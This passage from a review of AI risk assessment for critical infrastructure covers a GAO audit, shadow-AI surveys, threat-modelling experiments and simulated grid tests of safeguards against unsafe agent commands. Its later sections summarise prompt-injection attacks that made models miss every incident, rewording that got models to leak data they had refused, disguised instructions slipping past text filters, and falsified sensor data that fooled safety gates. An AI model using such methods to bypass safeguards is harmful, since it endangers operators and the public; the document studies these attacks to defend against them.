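| Identify safeguards | 16 | 1 missing | Yes |
| Match safeguards to risks | 0 | 7 partly complete, 10 missing | No |

The agencies described where their sectors used AI, and almost all listed safeguards, which GAO calls mitigation strategies. Some were specific, such as fail-safe systems and a kill switch for compromised AI systems. But no agency fully matched its safeguards to risks, and in ten of the assessments the agencies made no attempt to do so.

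One agency wrote that several strategies existed for keeping networks reliable but didn't name them. Another listed risks and safeguards separately for attacks that use AI, one of the three categories, without linking the safeguards to the risks. A waterworks with lists like these could not tell whether its text filter and its record checks dealt with the same threat, or that the dose limit dealt with all four.

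The audit is direct evidence on prioritisation because GAO checked each step separately. An agency can't rank safeguards until it knows which risks each one reduces. These agencies had threat categories, and most had named particular threats and safeguards, but they still had no ranking. However, GAO had no comparison group without the categories, so the audit can't show whether they helped, did harm or made no difference.

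### Why the assessments fell short

The table's last column suggests that agencies may just have filled in the template they were given. No agency completed the three activities that the template omitted or covered only in part, and nearly all completed the other three. Most agencies also told GAO that they had followed the template. If that is the explanation, adding a column headed "Which risk does this safeguard reduce?" to the template might have fixed much of the problem with almost no extra work.

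The deadline, which the agencies called a significant challenge, probably mattered too. But it explains the missing likelihood estimates better than the failure to match safeguards to risks. Estimating how often an attack will happen can take months of research, while an agency that has already listed its risks and safeguards could probably match them in a few days.

GAO suggests that agencies didn't match safeguards to risks partly because they hadn't yet evaluated the level of risk. That would explain why they didn't know which safeguards to prioritize, but not why they failed to record what each safeguard was for. An engineer doesn't need to know how often overflows happen to see that a float switch prevents them.

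Likelihood is harder to estimate. CISA officials told GAO that there was little historical data on AI in these sectors and that this might continue. If Leveson is right that nobody can accurately predict likelihood for a new system, GAO faulted the agencies for omitting a number they couldn't have known. The missing matches are therefore the more serious finding.

The agencies were also writing about whole sectors rather than individual plants. The EPA can't install safeguards such as float switches itself, and the time available to prevent harm varies widely within a single sector. An operator who knows the equipment might find it easier to match threats to safeguards than a federal agency covering 50,000 water systems.

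Even so, DHS drew on CISA's analysis of the assessments when it wrote its April 2024 guidelines. None of the 17 assessments had fully evaluated the level of risk, which may be one reason DHS didn't rank its three categories.

### The recommendation since 2024

GAO recommended that DHS quickly fix its guidance and template and share the changes with every agency involved, and DHS agreed. CISA had already issued a new template in August 2024, which covered specific threats, matched safeguards to particular uses of AI and allowed for percentages or rankings. GAO found that the new template still didn't fully cover likelihood or the level of risk.

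Matching a safeguard to a use is only a partial improvement. An agency could write "fail-safe" beside "pump scheduling" without saying whether the safeguard is meant to address a hallucination or a falsified reading. That omission matters a great deal for a text filter but hardly at all for a float switch, which works against both.

DHS first promised to finish the work by 31 March 2025. In February 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027. DHS attributed the delay to a wider review of federal infrastructure policy that followed a March 2025 executive order.

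A second round of assessments was due in January 2025, the same month President Trump revoked the order that required them. GAO's follow-up contains no findings on that round. Comparing the two rounds would have helped explain the earlier failure, because the same agencies would have used similar threat categories with a better form. If they had then matched safeguards to risks, the first form would look like the main cause of that failure.

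### How many operators use AI

Operators that use AI in OT are hard to count. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tried to map current uses before a workshop in June 2024 with people from government, research and five sectors, including water and energy. CSET often could not tell whether a reported use was real, planned or theoretical. It found no explicit example of generative AI in OT and concluded that nobody knew how many of the thousands of organisations in finance, energy and water used AI at all. Microsoft, which sells AI to such organisations, paid for the workshop.

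Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) gives a more recent figure. It announces research by the analyst firm Takepoint, sponsored by Nozomi and BlastWave, which both sell OT security products. A "robust" deployment is a high bar that a water company with one model for forecasting demand might not meet, so the share of companies that use some AI could be far higher than 8%.

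A survey's wording can also influence the answers. The introduction to Takepoint Research's *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* (2026) states that "governance is immature" and that risks are growing faster than most security programmes can respond. After reading this, respondents may be more inclined to describe their own company's governance as weak.

There seems to be no published data on what share of infrastructure operators formally assess AI risks, or on which AI threat lists they use. NERC's July 2025 survey comes fairly close. In it, utilities ranked attacks on AI tools against other risks, but they could do that without having assessed any AI.

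### AI that staff use without approval

Counts of official AI projects also miss a lot of everyday use. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian infrastructure organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Ten were in energy, ten in water and sewerage, and seven in communications. "Shadow AI" means AI that staff use without their employer's approval. Interviewees at 26 of the 27 organisations described it as common, and one interviewee guessed that it involved 80 or 90% of people. The remaining organisation had blocked unapproved tools early on.

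Most of this was office work, such as drafting reports, answering routine emails and finding out what regulations required. But staff had also uploaded engineering drawings and spreadsheets to public chatbots, and one interviewee had used unapproved AI to prepare a technical report. If a chatbot hallucinated a chlorine figure in such a report, an engineer who trusted it could pass the error on to the dosing controller. A check on the waterworks' official agent would not catch this, though an independent dose limit might. Industrial Cyber, a trade publication, similarly treats AI-generated alerts and recommendations as a more immediate concern than autonomous control.

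Vendors and administrators, as well as ordinary staff, had introduced unapproved AI. Vendors had switched on AI features in software that organisations already used, sometimes before anyone had assessed the risks. Administrators with wide permissions had installed tools without asking. An engineer who applies a threat list only to the company's approved AI projects would miss both, however good the list is.

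Interviewees reported no unapproved agents. This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence, because most were senior managers describing what they could see. At some organisations, managers had learned about home-made AI systems for searching documents only when their builders wanted to share them. An agent on an administrator's computer could stay hidden in the same way. Agents have also become easier to set up since the interviews ended.

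The known incidents were mostly minor, and nobody reported catastrophic harm. One organisation's monitoring software flagged more than 1,300 events in a month, and another had a privacy breach after someone shared code containing personal information. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues still call shadow AI a "simmering threat", because it leaves organisations with poor records of what AI did and what data it received.

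The managers may be biased because they have reasons to play down incidents at their own companies. The researchers may be biased too, because they work at CSIRO and some of them wrote the review by Thapa and colleagues, which had already argued for looking at the whole system rather than at individual attacks. The researchers recruited interviewees through professional networks and included no transport operators, so the findings may not hold for a railway or an airport.

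The study also provides rare evidence of how managers choose safeguards, and their reasons were mostly practical. Many organisations offered an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot, because staff without one would find their own. Many preferred monitoring to blocking, partly because a ban could lead staff to use personal phones, where the company couldn't monitor them. Some had not adopted stricter measures because they hadn't yet seen enough harm to justify them.

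DeepSeek, a Chinese AI system, was the only one that every organisation blocked, and they did so after government advice. This was the only uniform response, perhaps because an instruction about one named product is much easier to act on than a list of ten risks, but a measure that is easy to adopt does not necessarily prevent much harm.

### Tracing the 48-hour figure

Staff who can run a plant by hand are a safeguard against nearly every AI threat. The OT Cyber Coalition made this kind of resilience a central theme of its November 2026 report, which makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. Nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and the security industry attended the coalition's four roundtables. The coalition has a commercial interest in some of its advice, because its members include security vendors and one of the report's three themes is the use of AI-based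 defences in OT. The roundtables also can't show how common a problem is, because the participants were not a representative sample of operators.

The IT Nerd quotes John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, who calls the recommendations great advice that operators needed 15 or 20 years ago. He argues that people who write such guidance often don't understand how hard it is to replace or isolate old equipment without interrupting essential services. If he is right, a better threat list would do little to help operators who already know which safeguards they need but can't install them.

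The coalition took its 15% figure for manual operation beyond 48 hours from a SANS survey. The number and wording match SANS's 2026 survey of industrial security, published a week before the coalition's report. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep producing safely by hand, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Fifteen per cent said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know.

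The coalition's 15% figure is therefore accurate but incomplete. The largest group of respondents didn't know, and some of them may work at plants that would manage, so the figure doesn't mean that the other 85% of plants would fail. The respondents were also industrial security specialists, and plant operators might have answered with more or less confidence.

SANS also surveyed senior security executives, and every one who answered expected production to continue if an attacker compromised the company's business IT. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, points out that the two groups answered different questions and that SANS doesn't say how many executives took part. A plant can lose its office network and keep its SCADA system, so both groups could be right, and the executives weren't necessarily overconfident. Hinton also lists seven security vendors as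 sponsors, and SANS sells training, so all of them benefit when readers feel unprepared.

These questions can help an engineer rank safeguards, even though they weren't about AI. Only 29% of respondents tested their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% had never formally tested them. A utility that doesn't know whether it could run by hand for 48 hours could find out with a weekend drill, keeping the central system on standby. The drill would show whether the plant has a working fallback, whichever AI threat made it necessary.

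On suppliers, 58% of respondents expected to shut down or be unable to operate within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared, and only 20% had a fully working programme for supply-chain risk. Many operators would find it hard to follow the recommendation in the waterworks example to buy the dose limit from a different company than the agent.

However, surveys are a poor source of likelihoods for risk scoring. In the SANS survey, 34% of respondents reported an incident in their control systems during the past year. In Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators Say a Cyberattack Has* (2026), 58% of 2,000 business and technology leaders reported attacks that affected operations. Claroty sells protection for such systems and helped sponsor the SANS survey. The two surveys asked different people about different kinds of event, and neither figure is specific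 to AI. Using 58% instead of 34% as the likelihood would raise every expected loss by about 70%.

### Naming a framework and using it

A company might name a framework in a survey because its security policy mentions it, because someone has checked the plant against it, or because the framework changed what the company bought. Only the last reason would show that the framework helps people choose safeguards.

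In an older SANS survey, probably from 2023, 45% of organisations used ATT&CK for ICS, the version of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue for industrial control systems. Of those, 57% used it for a formal check of which attack techniques they had covered, or about 26% of all organisations surveyed (0.45 × 0.57). Such a check finds gaps in a plant's defences but doesn't show which gap to close first, so the share that used the catalogue to choose a safeguard could be smaller still.

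The share among all operators is probably lower. Nearly half of the respondents held an industrial security certificate from SANS's own certification body, so they were likely to know more about frameworks than most people who run pumping stations. Lists of AI threats are newer than ATT&CK and change more often, so their formal use may be even rarer.

A company may want to use a framework but have nobody responsible for applying it. One participant in the CSET workshop described AI risk as a "hot potato" that executives pass around. CSET also found that organisations were often unsure how to combine NIST's AI framework with its cybersecurity framework. A company could truthfully name both frameworks in a survey even if nobody there was responsible for applying either.

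NERC's staff scored their risks and matched them to protective measures, while none of the 17 federal assessments did both. But a sensible engineer might have recommended the same measures, such as multi-factor authentication, without the exercise. To find out whether a threat list made any difference, researchers would have to ask operators what they had planned to buy before reading it, and which safeguards they bought, postponed or dropped because of it.

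## What experiments with human analysts show about threat lists

Unlike the surveys, experiments can compare people who have a threat list with similar people who don't. A list could help them find more threats, miss fewer, choose better safeguards or rank those safeguards better, and one of these can improve without the others. For example, an analyst who finds ten threats instead of five has still missed most of them if there were fifty, and may still spend the budget on the wrong threat. Most of the experiments focus on finding threats, and many predate AI agents.

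### Air traffic professionals with a catalogue

The experiment closest to this question took place in 2014 and tested whether catalogues of threats and security controls help people who work in air traffic management. *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls in Security Risk Assessment* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) reports the experiment, and *Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Labunets, 2016) gives a fuller account. Fifteen professionals from Italian companies spent two days assessing a remotely operated control tower, where controllers watch an airport through cameras and other sensors. All used the same risk assessment method.

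Five people worked without a catalogue. Another five worked with one written for air traffic, which listed 32 threats and 51 safeguards. The last five had a general catalogue from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which listed 621 threats and 1,444 safeguards.

Two independent air traffic security experts rated each person's threats and safeguards from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). A 2 meant they weren't specific to the tower, a 4 meant they were, and a 5 meant the threats were also significant and the safeguards effective. Labunets didn't use the number of threats as a measure, because anyone with a catalogue could copy a long list.

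| Group | People | Average for threats | Average for safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security knowledge, with a catalogue | 4 | 4.12 | 3.75 |
| Security knowledge, no catalogue | 5 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| No security knowledge, with a catalogue | 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Among people who knew about security, those with a catalogue did much better on both threats (p = 0.02) and safeguards (p = 0.03). These differences are statistically significant, but they come from only nine people, and the four with catalogues may have been more able to begin with.

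The catalogues also contained safeguards. One user of the air traffic catalogue said that finding the safeguards was mechanical once they had identified a threat. The higher marks for safeguards may therefore be due more to the links between threats and safeguards than to the threat categories. A list without such links, like the three categories that DHS published in 2024, might not help in the same way.

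The results for people without security knowledge are much less clear. De Gramatica and colleagues originally concluded that non-experts with catalogues produced work of the same quality as security experts without them, which would help a small water company that can't afford a security specialist. Labunets, Massacci and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis* and found the comparison inconclusive. The groups were small, and although no difference was found between them, the data couldn't rule out a difference of 0.7 points or more, which Labunets and colleagues considered large enough to matter.

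Both groups also averaged between "poor" and "fair", so even if they were equal, neither did well. Every non-expert had a catalogue, so the experiment can't show whether the catalogues helped them.

The assessors' comments suggest that the catalogues didn't supply threats specific to air traffic. One assessor rated a participant's work excellent because nobody else had named such a threat, the loss of separation, in which two aircraft fly too close together. This is a hazard in the sense used for the pump and the breaker. Ten of the 15 participants had a catalogue, so having one wasn't enough to bring this threat to mind.

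Another participant accepted high-impact risks such as radar jamming. One assessor rated this person's safeguards "bad" for that reason. The other rated them "fair" but also noted that the participant had called most risks tolerable and so left those risks without safeguards. A mistake in judging risk had therefore affected the choice of safeguards. The experiment didn't separately measure how well participants ranked risks, so it can't show whether catalogues make such mistakes more or less common.

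### Specific and general catalogues

*Which security catalogue is better for novices?* is the title of a related experiment with 18 master's students, who worked in pairs on the same control tower. Five pairs used the air traffic catalogue and four used the general one. *Which security catalogue is better for novices?* (2015) covers the comparison, and the later reanalysis gives these averages:

| Measure (1 to 5) | Air traffic catalogue | General catalogue |
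|---|---|---|
| Quality of threats, rated by experts | 3.33 | 3.08 |
| Quality of safeguards, rated by experts | 3.27 | 3.58 |
| Usefulness for finding threats, rated by students | 3.64 | 3.07 |
| Usefulness for finding safeguards, rated by students | 3.71 | 3.21 |

The students found the air traffic catalogue more useful, a statistically significant difference, but the quality of their work did not differ significantly. Asking engineers whether they like a taxonomy is therefore a poor substitute for checking what they produce with it.

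This is reason for some caution about writing an AI threat list for water, which seems to have none. Engineers might welcome the list without doing better work. But nine pairs are too few to detect a modest improvement, and the students knew nothing about air traffic. An experienced water engineer could probably make better use of an entry about chlorine sensors than a computer science student.

The length of a list may also matter. In the experiment with professionals, a participant working without a catalogue saw colleagues get lost in the general catalogue and keep returning to the same two or three items. OWASP's ten entries for agents are unlikely to cause this problem, but ATLAS, with more than a hundred techniques and sub-techniques, could.

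People with security knowledge mostly worked from their own experience first, then used the catalogues as a checklist for anything they had forgotten. People without that knowledge used the catalogues as a starting point. Many engineers assessing an AI agent will know the plant well but be new to the threats. They could wait to use the list until they search for causes, as in STPA.

### What STRIDE users find and miss

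STRIDE is a Microsoft method that sorts threats into six categories:

- spoofing, or pretending to be someone else
- tampering
- repudiation, or denying having done something
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, or gaining access that one shouldn't have

In Microsoft's threat modeling technique, analysts draw a diagram of how data moves through a system, then work through checklists of concrete threats for each part. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how well this worked for 57 master's students analysing a newspaper's digital publishing system.

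In the first two years of the study, ten teams found an average of 1.8 correct threats per hour, not counting the time spent writing them up. About 19% of the threats they reported were wrong, and they missed about 64% of those that applied. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system that already had some safeguards. They found 0.5 correct threats per hour. Of the threats they reported, 24% were wrong, and they missed 69% of those that applied.

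Results varied widely around the averages, even though the teams had the same training and checklists. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Spending longer didn't reliably help. The students didn't find the method hard, and they seemed unaware of how much they had missed. This is worrying for safety assurance, because a completed STRIDE table can make engineers more confident than the analysis justifies.

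The study had no group working without STRIDE, so the 64% doesn't show that the method failed. The students might have missed more without it. The researchers also took their list of applicable threats from STRIDE's checklists, so a team couldn't lose marks for overlooking a threat the checklists left out. In a similar test of OWASP's list for agents, a team might get full marks without ever considering hallucination, because the list has no entry for it.

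There is weak evidence that STRIDE improved safeguards. The third-year teams wrote security requirements before and after using it. Beforehand, they mostly assumed that some login existed. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that were hard to guess, sessions that expired, and monitoring for suspicious login attempts. They also added second layers of protection in case the first failed. But the students had more practice by then, and the form for recording each threat included a question about how to prevent it. Either could also have contributed to the change. Scandariato and colleagues treat these observations as a starting point for a proper experiment.

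### Other ways of looking for threats

*Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes a larger comparison by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, with more than 250 participants ranging from novices to professionals. Teams analysed a drone and an aircraft maintenance app using STRIDE or one of two less structured methods, Security Cards and Persona non Grata. With Security Cards, people brainstorm about attackers' motives, resources and methods. With Persona non Grata, they imagine particular attackers in detail, such as a rejected job applicant who uses stolen radio equipment to release sewage.

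None of the methods led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. Security Cards uncovered the most types of threat, but results varied a lot between teams, as they did with STRIDE. Persona non Grata had a narrower focus and gave the most consistent results. A utility that wanted to catch unusual threats might prefer Security Cards, while one that needed comparable results from twenty pumping stations might prefer Persona non Grata, with its imagined attackers. But both methods start from a person with a motive, so neither naturally leads analysts to think of hallucination.

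Starting with risk may change which threats receive attention. In a comparison involving industrial experts, those who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats as those who considered it last, and they discussed in more detail whether attacks were feasible. Those who considered risk last found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished sooner. The two groups were equally productive overall. This supports starting from consequences, at least when there is money for only a few safeguards, but finding more high-priority threats does not ensure that analysts will choose the right safeguards.

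Practitioners can learn such methods at work. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) summarises a 2018 case study in which Stevens and colleagues taught a risk-first method to 25 people at an organisation that had never used threat modelling. The participants' results were very accurate. Because the study covered only one organisation, it can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of training people and giving them time to think about threats.

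### STPA against older safety methods

Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found more accident scenarios than older methods in every comparison and took less time. An independent experiment supports only the claim about accident scenarios. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students apply STPA and two older methods, fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), to the software that controls train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings. In FMEA, analysts work out how each component could fail and what would follow.

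Students identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA, but took longer. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. Experienced analysts might be faster, so the result doesn't disprove Leveson and Thomas's claim about time, but a utility trying STPA for the first time should expect it to be slow.

A safety requirement, such as "the doors must not open while the train is moving", is closer to a safeguard than a threat is. But Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured effectiveness by counting different requirements, which doesn't show whether the extra ones would prevent much harm. FMEA also gives each failure a priority score based on its severity, frequency and chance of detection, but the experiment didn't test whether those scores helped engineers prioritize their work better. It also didn't include the security version of STPA or a threat list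 like STRIDE, so we can't conclude from it whether engineers should start from threats or from losses.

### Analysts with language models

Engineers can now ask a language model for threats as well as look them up. The best recent evidence on the effect of this help comes from penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared 40 people in 20 matched pairs, where only one person in each pair could use a language model. Those with a model identified an average of 9.4 high-severity or critical weaknesses, against 4.1 for those without. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the model both scored higher and found more weaknesses.

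The two groups together made 120 distinct findings. The group with models missed 16 of these (13%), and the group without them missed 58 (48%). The 16 included ten high-severity findings and one critical finding, and the person with the highest individual score worked without a model. A company that relied entirely on people with models could therefore still overlook serious problems.

An engineer who asks a model what could go wrong at a future waterworks can't test the answers by trying the attacks, as a penetration tester can. This makes plausible but irrelevant threats harder to reject.

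*Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025) is closer to that situation. Experts judged a model's help with a risk assessment of forestry machinery and its software. Nine pointed out missing information, although six found the assessment useful even though it was generic. Nine also liked having the model criticise an existing assessment, which resembles the way security experts used the air traffic catalogues. They wanted to see the reasoning behind its risk levels. These opinions don't show whether the model's output led anyone to choose better safeguards.

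In *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025), three security analysts accepted or rejected models' suggestions at four stages of hunting for intruders, including setting priorities and responding. They accepted more suggestions from stronger general-purpose models, particularly when the models followed a standard sequence of steps. This evidence about ranking and safeguards is rare but limited, because an analyst can accept a sensible-looking order of priorities that would leave the worst hazard until last. The evaluation also didn't compare the analysts' decisions with and without the models' help.

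### Agreement on categories

If two engineers put the same incident in different categories, a company can't safely compare their counts or use them to set budgets. The experiments provide only indirect evidence of how often this happens. The two experts who marked the STRIDE reports disagreed on fewer than 4% of 260 threats, but they were judging whether each threat was correct, and they had agreed beforehand on which threats applied. Two plant engineers seeing OWASP's list for the first time would have no such agreement to work from.

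Language models also have difficulty with classification. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tested them on threat analysts' daily work and found that they reduced the workload but had difficulty matching reports to ATT&CK techniques. The tests date from March 2026, so newer models may do better.

Measuring agreement properly means allowing for luck. Suppose two engineers sort 50 incidents into the five categories from ASD's ACSC and agree on 30 of them, or 60%. If each engineer used all five categories equally often, they would agree on about 20% by chance. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

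(0.60 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.50.

The two engineers achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The five categories overlap, which could easily produce agreement this low even if both engineers understood every incident perfectly.

Disagreement about categories doesn't always matter. Two engineers may categorize an agent's false report about a repair crew differently and still both recommend a padlock on the breaker. But if one recommends a padlock and the other recommends better record-keeping, the crew could be in danger. Researchers should therefore measure agreement on safeguards as well as on categories.

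### Which outcomes the experiments measured

| Study | More threats found | Fewer missed | Better safeguards | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Gramatica and colleagues | Rated quality instead of number | No | Yes, rated by experts | No |
| *Which security catalogue is better for novices?* | Rated quality instead of number | No | Yes, rated by experts | No |
| Scandariato and colleagues | Counted, with no comparison group | Counted, with no comparison group | Informal comparison before and after | No |
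| Mead | Compared three methods | Compared with professionals' findings | No | No |
| Abdulkhaleq and Wagner | Counted safety requirements instead | No | Counted requirements, not their value | No |
| *Beyond Automation* | Yes, for weaknesses | Yes, relative to all findings | No | No |
| *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* | No | No | Analysts' acceptance only | Analysts' acceptance only |

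None of these studies gave a taxonomy of AI-agent threats to engineers who run a power grid, a waterworks or a railway. The air traffic experiment comes closest because its participants knew the industry, but its catalogues covered ordinary security threats. An AI threat list could help such people more than an ordinary one, since prompt injection is probably less familiar to them than a stolen password, or it could help them less, since most entries in the AI lists don't cover aircraft, pumps or breakers.

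A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could describe the waterworks agent to a group of water engineers and ask them to choose two safeguards. Half would then read OWASP's list for agents, while the other half studied the plant for the same amount of time without it, and everyone would choose again. The researchers could test both sets of choices in a simulated waterworks, so that the results didn't depend on whether an assessor liked how the engineers worded their choices.

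Such a test would need more people than the air traffic experiment had. If scores varied by about 0.7 points from person to person on a five-point scale, researchers would need roughly 31 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point improvement. The comparison that found a benefit for security experts had four people in one group and five in the other.

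## What experiments with agents in simulated infrastructure show

In a simulated grid or plant, researchers can send the same unsafe command through several safeguards and count how often each one stops it. The experiments with human analysts had no such test, so they couldn't show whether the safeguards people chose would have worked. The most detailed simulation tests so far involve electricity, and several of them examine consequence gates, which work on the same principle as the railway interlocking and the waterworks dose limit.

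### Early tests on text

Ruan and colleagues (2023) named threats to language models in power systems but did not test any. Li, Yang and Sun tested two kinds of attack on five models in *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (2024).

In the first test, the models read 423 news messages and judged whether each described an incident at a renewable energy site. GPT-4 was right 93.8% of the time. But when Li and colleagues added text telling the models to answer "no", all five did so for every message and missed every real incident. In the second test, the models held data about individual utilities' meters and were told to give out only summaries. Every model refused a plain request for the data all 100 times, but handed it over all 100 times when the researchers reworded the request.

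Nothing physical depended on these answers, and Li and colleagues did not test any safeguards. Newer models may resist these particular attacks, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of later work, concludes that defences against prompt injection still only partly reduce the risk.

An engineer could classify both attacks as prompt injection, but they need different safeguards. Keeping the detailed data away from the model would stop the leak but would not prevent the missed incidents. To catch those, the utility would need another source of information, such as its own sensors at the site.

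### A gate that checks the effect of each command

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, tested a consequence gate on a standard 14-bus model of a power grid with five generators and 20 lines. (A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect.) The gate's rule is

G(x, a) = 1[a is well formed] × 1[f(x, a) is in S].

Here *x* is the current state of the grid, *a* is the proposed command, and *f*(*x*, *a*) is the state that a computer model of the grid predicts after the command. *S* is the set of safe states, in which the grid stays connected, every line and generator stays within its limits, and no more than a set amount of customer demand is cut off. Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 if false, so the gate releases a command only if both statements are true. Otherwise the gate blocks the command, and a human operator receives a list of the limits that the command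 would have broken.

Rafy ran 1,000 trials, half of which included an attack, and sent the same commands through four arrangements. The last column is calculated from the overall rates he reports.

| Safeguard | Unsafe commands released under attack (of 421) | Unsafe commands released without an attack (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 421 | 40 |
| Check that the command is well formed | 421 | 40 |
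| Text filter | 210 | 40 |
| Consequence gate | 0 | 0 |

The text filter, which looked for telltale phrases, caught openly worded instructions and those that claimed a false role, but missed disguised instructions and those planted in a retrieved procedure. It also let through all 40 unsafe commands that arose without an attack, since there was no hostile text to find. An engineer who treated the whole problem as prompt injection and used only the filter would still have had 250 unsafe commands. The gate worked the same way regardless of what caused an unsafe command.

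However, the zero is weak evidence that the gate works, because the gate used the same grid model, measurements and line ratings that Rafy used to decide which commands were unsafe. Unless the code had a bug, the gate could not misjudge a command. The 421 also doesn't measure how often a real agent would follow an injected instruction. Rafy used a random program instead of a language model to propose the commands, and he set it to choose an unsafe one 84% of the time under attack.

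Rafy therefore ran a second experiment in which the gate had inaccurate information. When customer demand at each bus differed from the measured value by up to 20%, the gate accepted 5.63% of unsafe commands. When lines could carry 20% less than the limits in the gate's records, it accepted 30.09%. For example, if a line's recorded limit is 100 megawatts but its true limit is 80, the gate will approve a command that puts 90 on it. Errors in demand did less harm because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out.

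The gate never blocked a safe command in these trials, so a utility may be able to make it stricter by lowering every recorded rating by a safety margin, though the gate would then block some safe commands. Checking the recorded ratings for errors might be a better first step. None of the general threat lists has an entry for an out-of-date line rating, although it would fit under CISA's data quality heading.

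The experiment has other limits. Rafy invented the line ratings, tested one command at a time, and used a simplified calculation that ignores voltage.

### When the grid is already overloaded

Rafy's mismatch experiment excluded trials in which the grid was unsafe before the command, but a real operator can't exclude those cases. After a storm, several lines may be overloaded at once, and relieving them may take several commands. A gate that approves a command only if it leaves the grid fully safe would block the first step of any recovery that needs several.

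*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3-14B in a small simulated grid. In 21 attempts at recoveries that needed more than one command, the agent succeeded once with no gate and never with the strict gate. With a gate that compared each line before and after the command, it succeeded in all 21, because it had to look for a better command after each rejection.

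This gate releases a command if no new line becomes overloaded and no existing overload grows by more than about 5%. Adding all the overloads into one score would be simpler, but the total can fall even when one line's overload grows dangerously. For example, if two lines are each 10 units over their limits and a command would leave one 19 over and the other 0.1 over, the total would fall from 20 to 19.1 although one overload would almost double. With the best version of a gate that used the total, the agent recovered in only 9 of 21 attempts.

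A gate that checks only which lines are overloaded, and not by how much, also has problems. It led to recovery in 20 of 21 attempts, and a utility that looked at recovery alone would have seen almost no difference between it and the full line-by-line rule. But in harder tests with two kinds of limit, it admitted 63.2% of 42,410 unsafe actions, while the full rule admitted none.

Zhou and colleagues assume that an attacker can rewrite the agent's instructions and everything it reads, but cannot alter the gate's simulator, which always predicts the result of a command exactly. The gate applies the same rule to injected and hallucinated commands, so knowing the threat's category would not have helped anyone choose between these gates. Knowing the state of the grid would have helped, since the strict gate is workable on a normal day but useless after the storm.

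### When the agent and the gate read the same false data

A gate usually relies on the same sensors and records about the grid as the agent. If those are wrong, the same error may lead the agent to propose a dangerous action and the gate to approve it. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) calls this shared-evidence failure. In the waterworks example, the agent and the dose limit share a flow meter, which would create the same weakness. A railway interlocking largely avoids it because it detects trains with its own equipment on the track.

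Xia simulated a local electricity network with 123 buses (connection points) and 26 solar installations. The operator limits how much power each installation may export, and an agent handles requests to relax those limits. More solar power raises the voltage, which must not exceed 1.05 times its nominal value. The agent and the gate received only measurements and records, as they would at a utility, and not the true state of the network. Because the simulation held that true state, Xia could compare each decision with what would really have happened.

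A utility has sensors at only a few points in such a network. Software combines their readings with demand forecasts to estimate the voltage everywhere else, and bad-data detection flags readings that don't fit the rest. But few other readings can be used to check a solar installation's report of its own output, so the estimate mostly follows that report. For a typical installation, falsifying the reported power by 100 kilowatts increases the gap between the report and the estimate by only about 1 kilowatt. An attacker who controls the reports can therefore shift the estimate without triggering bad-data detection.

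Xia's remedy is to read a few customers' smart meters, which reach the utility through a separate channel, and to check at each one that

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ 1.05.

Suppose the true voltage is 1.042 and the request would raise it by 0.010, to an unsafe 1.052. False solar data lower the estimate to 1.037, so an ordinary gate predicts 1.047 and approves the request. The new gate adds 0.010 to the smart meter's reading of 1.042, gets 1.052, and rejects the request.

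Xia's full gate adds a trial step, in which the operator releases a quarter or half of the requested power and compares the actual change in voltage with the prediction. The table gives results from 1,654 requests. The last column shows the results when there was no attack and no error.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, false solar data | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase in records | Safe requests rejected |
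|---|---|---|---|
| Grid model with bad-data detection | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| New readings from the same solar devices | 82% | 29% | 18% |
| Independent smart meters | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Trial step alone | 94% | 21% | 3% |
| Smart meters and trial step | 3% | 12% | 22% |

Under attack, the full gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests, while the grid model with bad-data detection approved 95%. A safety margin was a poor substitute because the attacker could aim just inside it, and a margin wide enough to stop most attacks also rejected every safe request.

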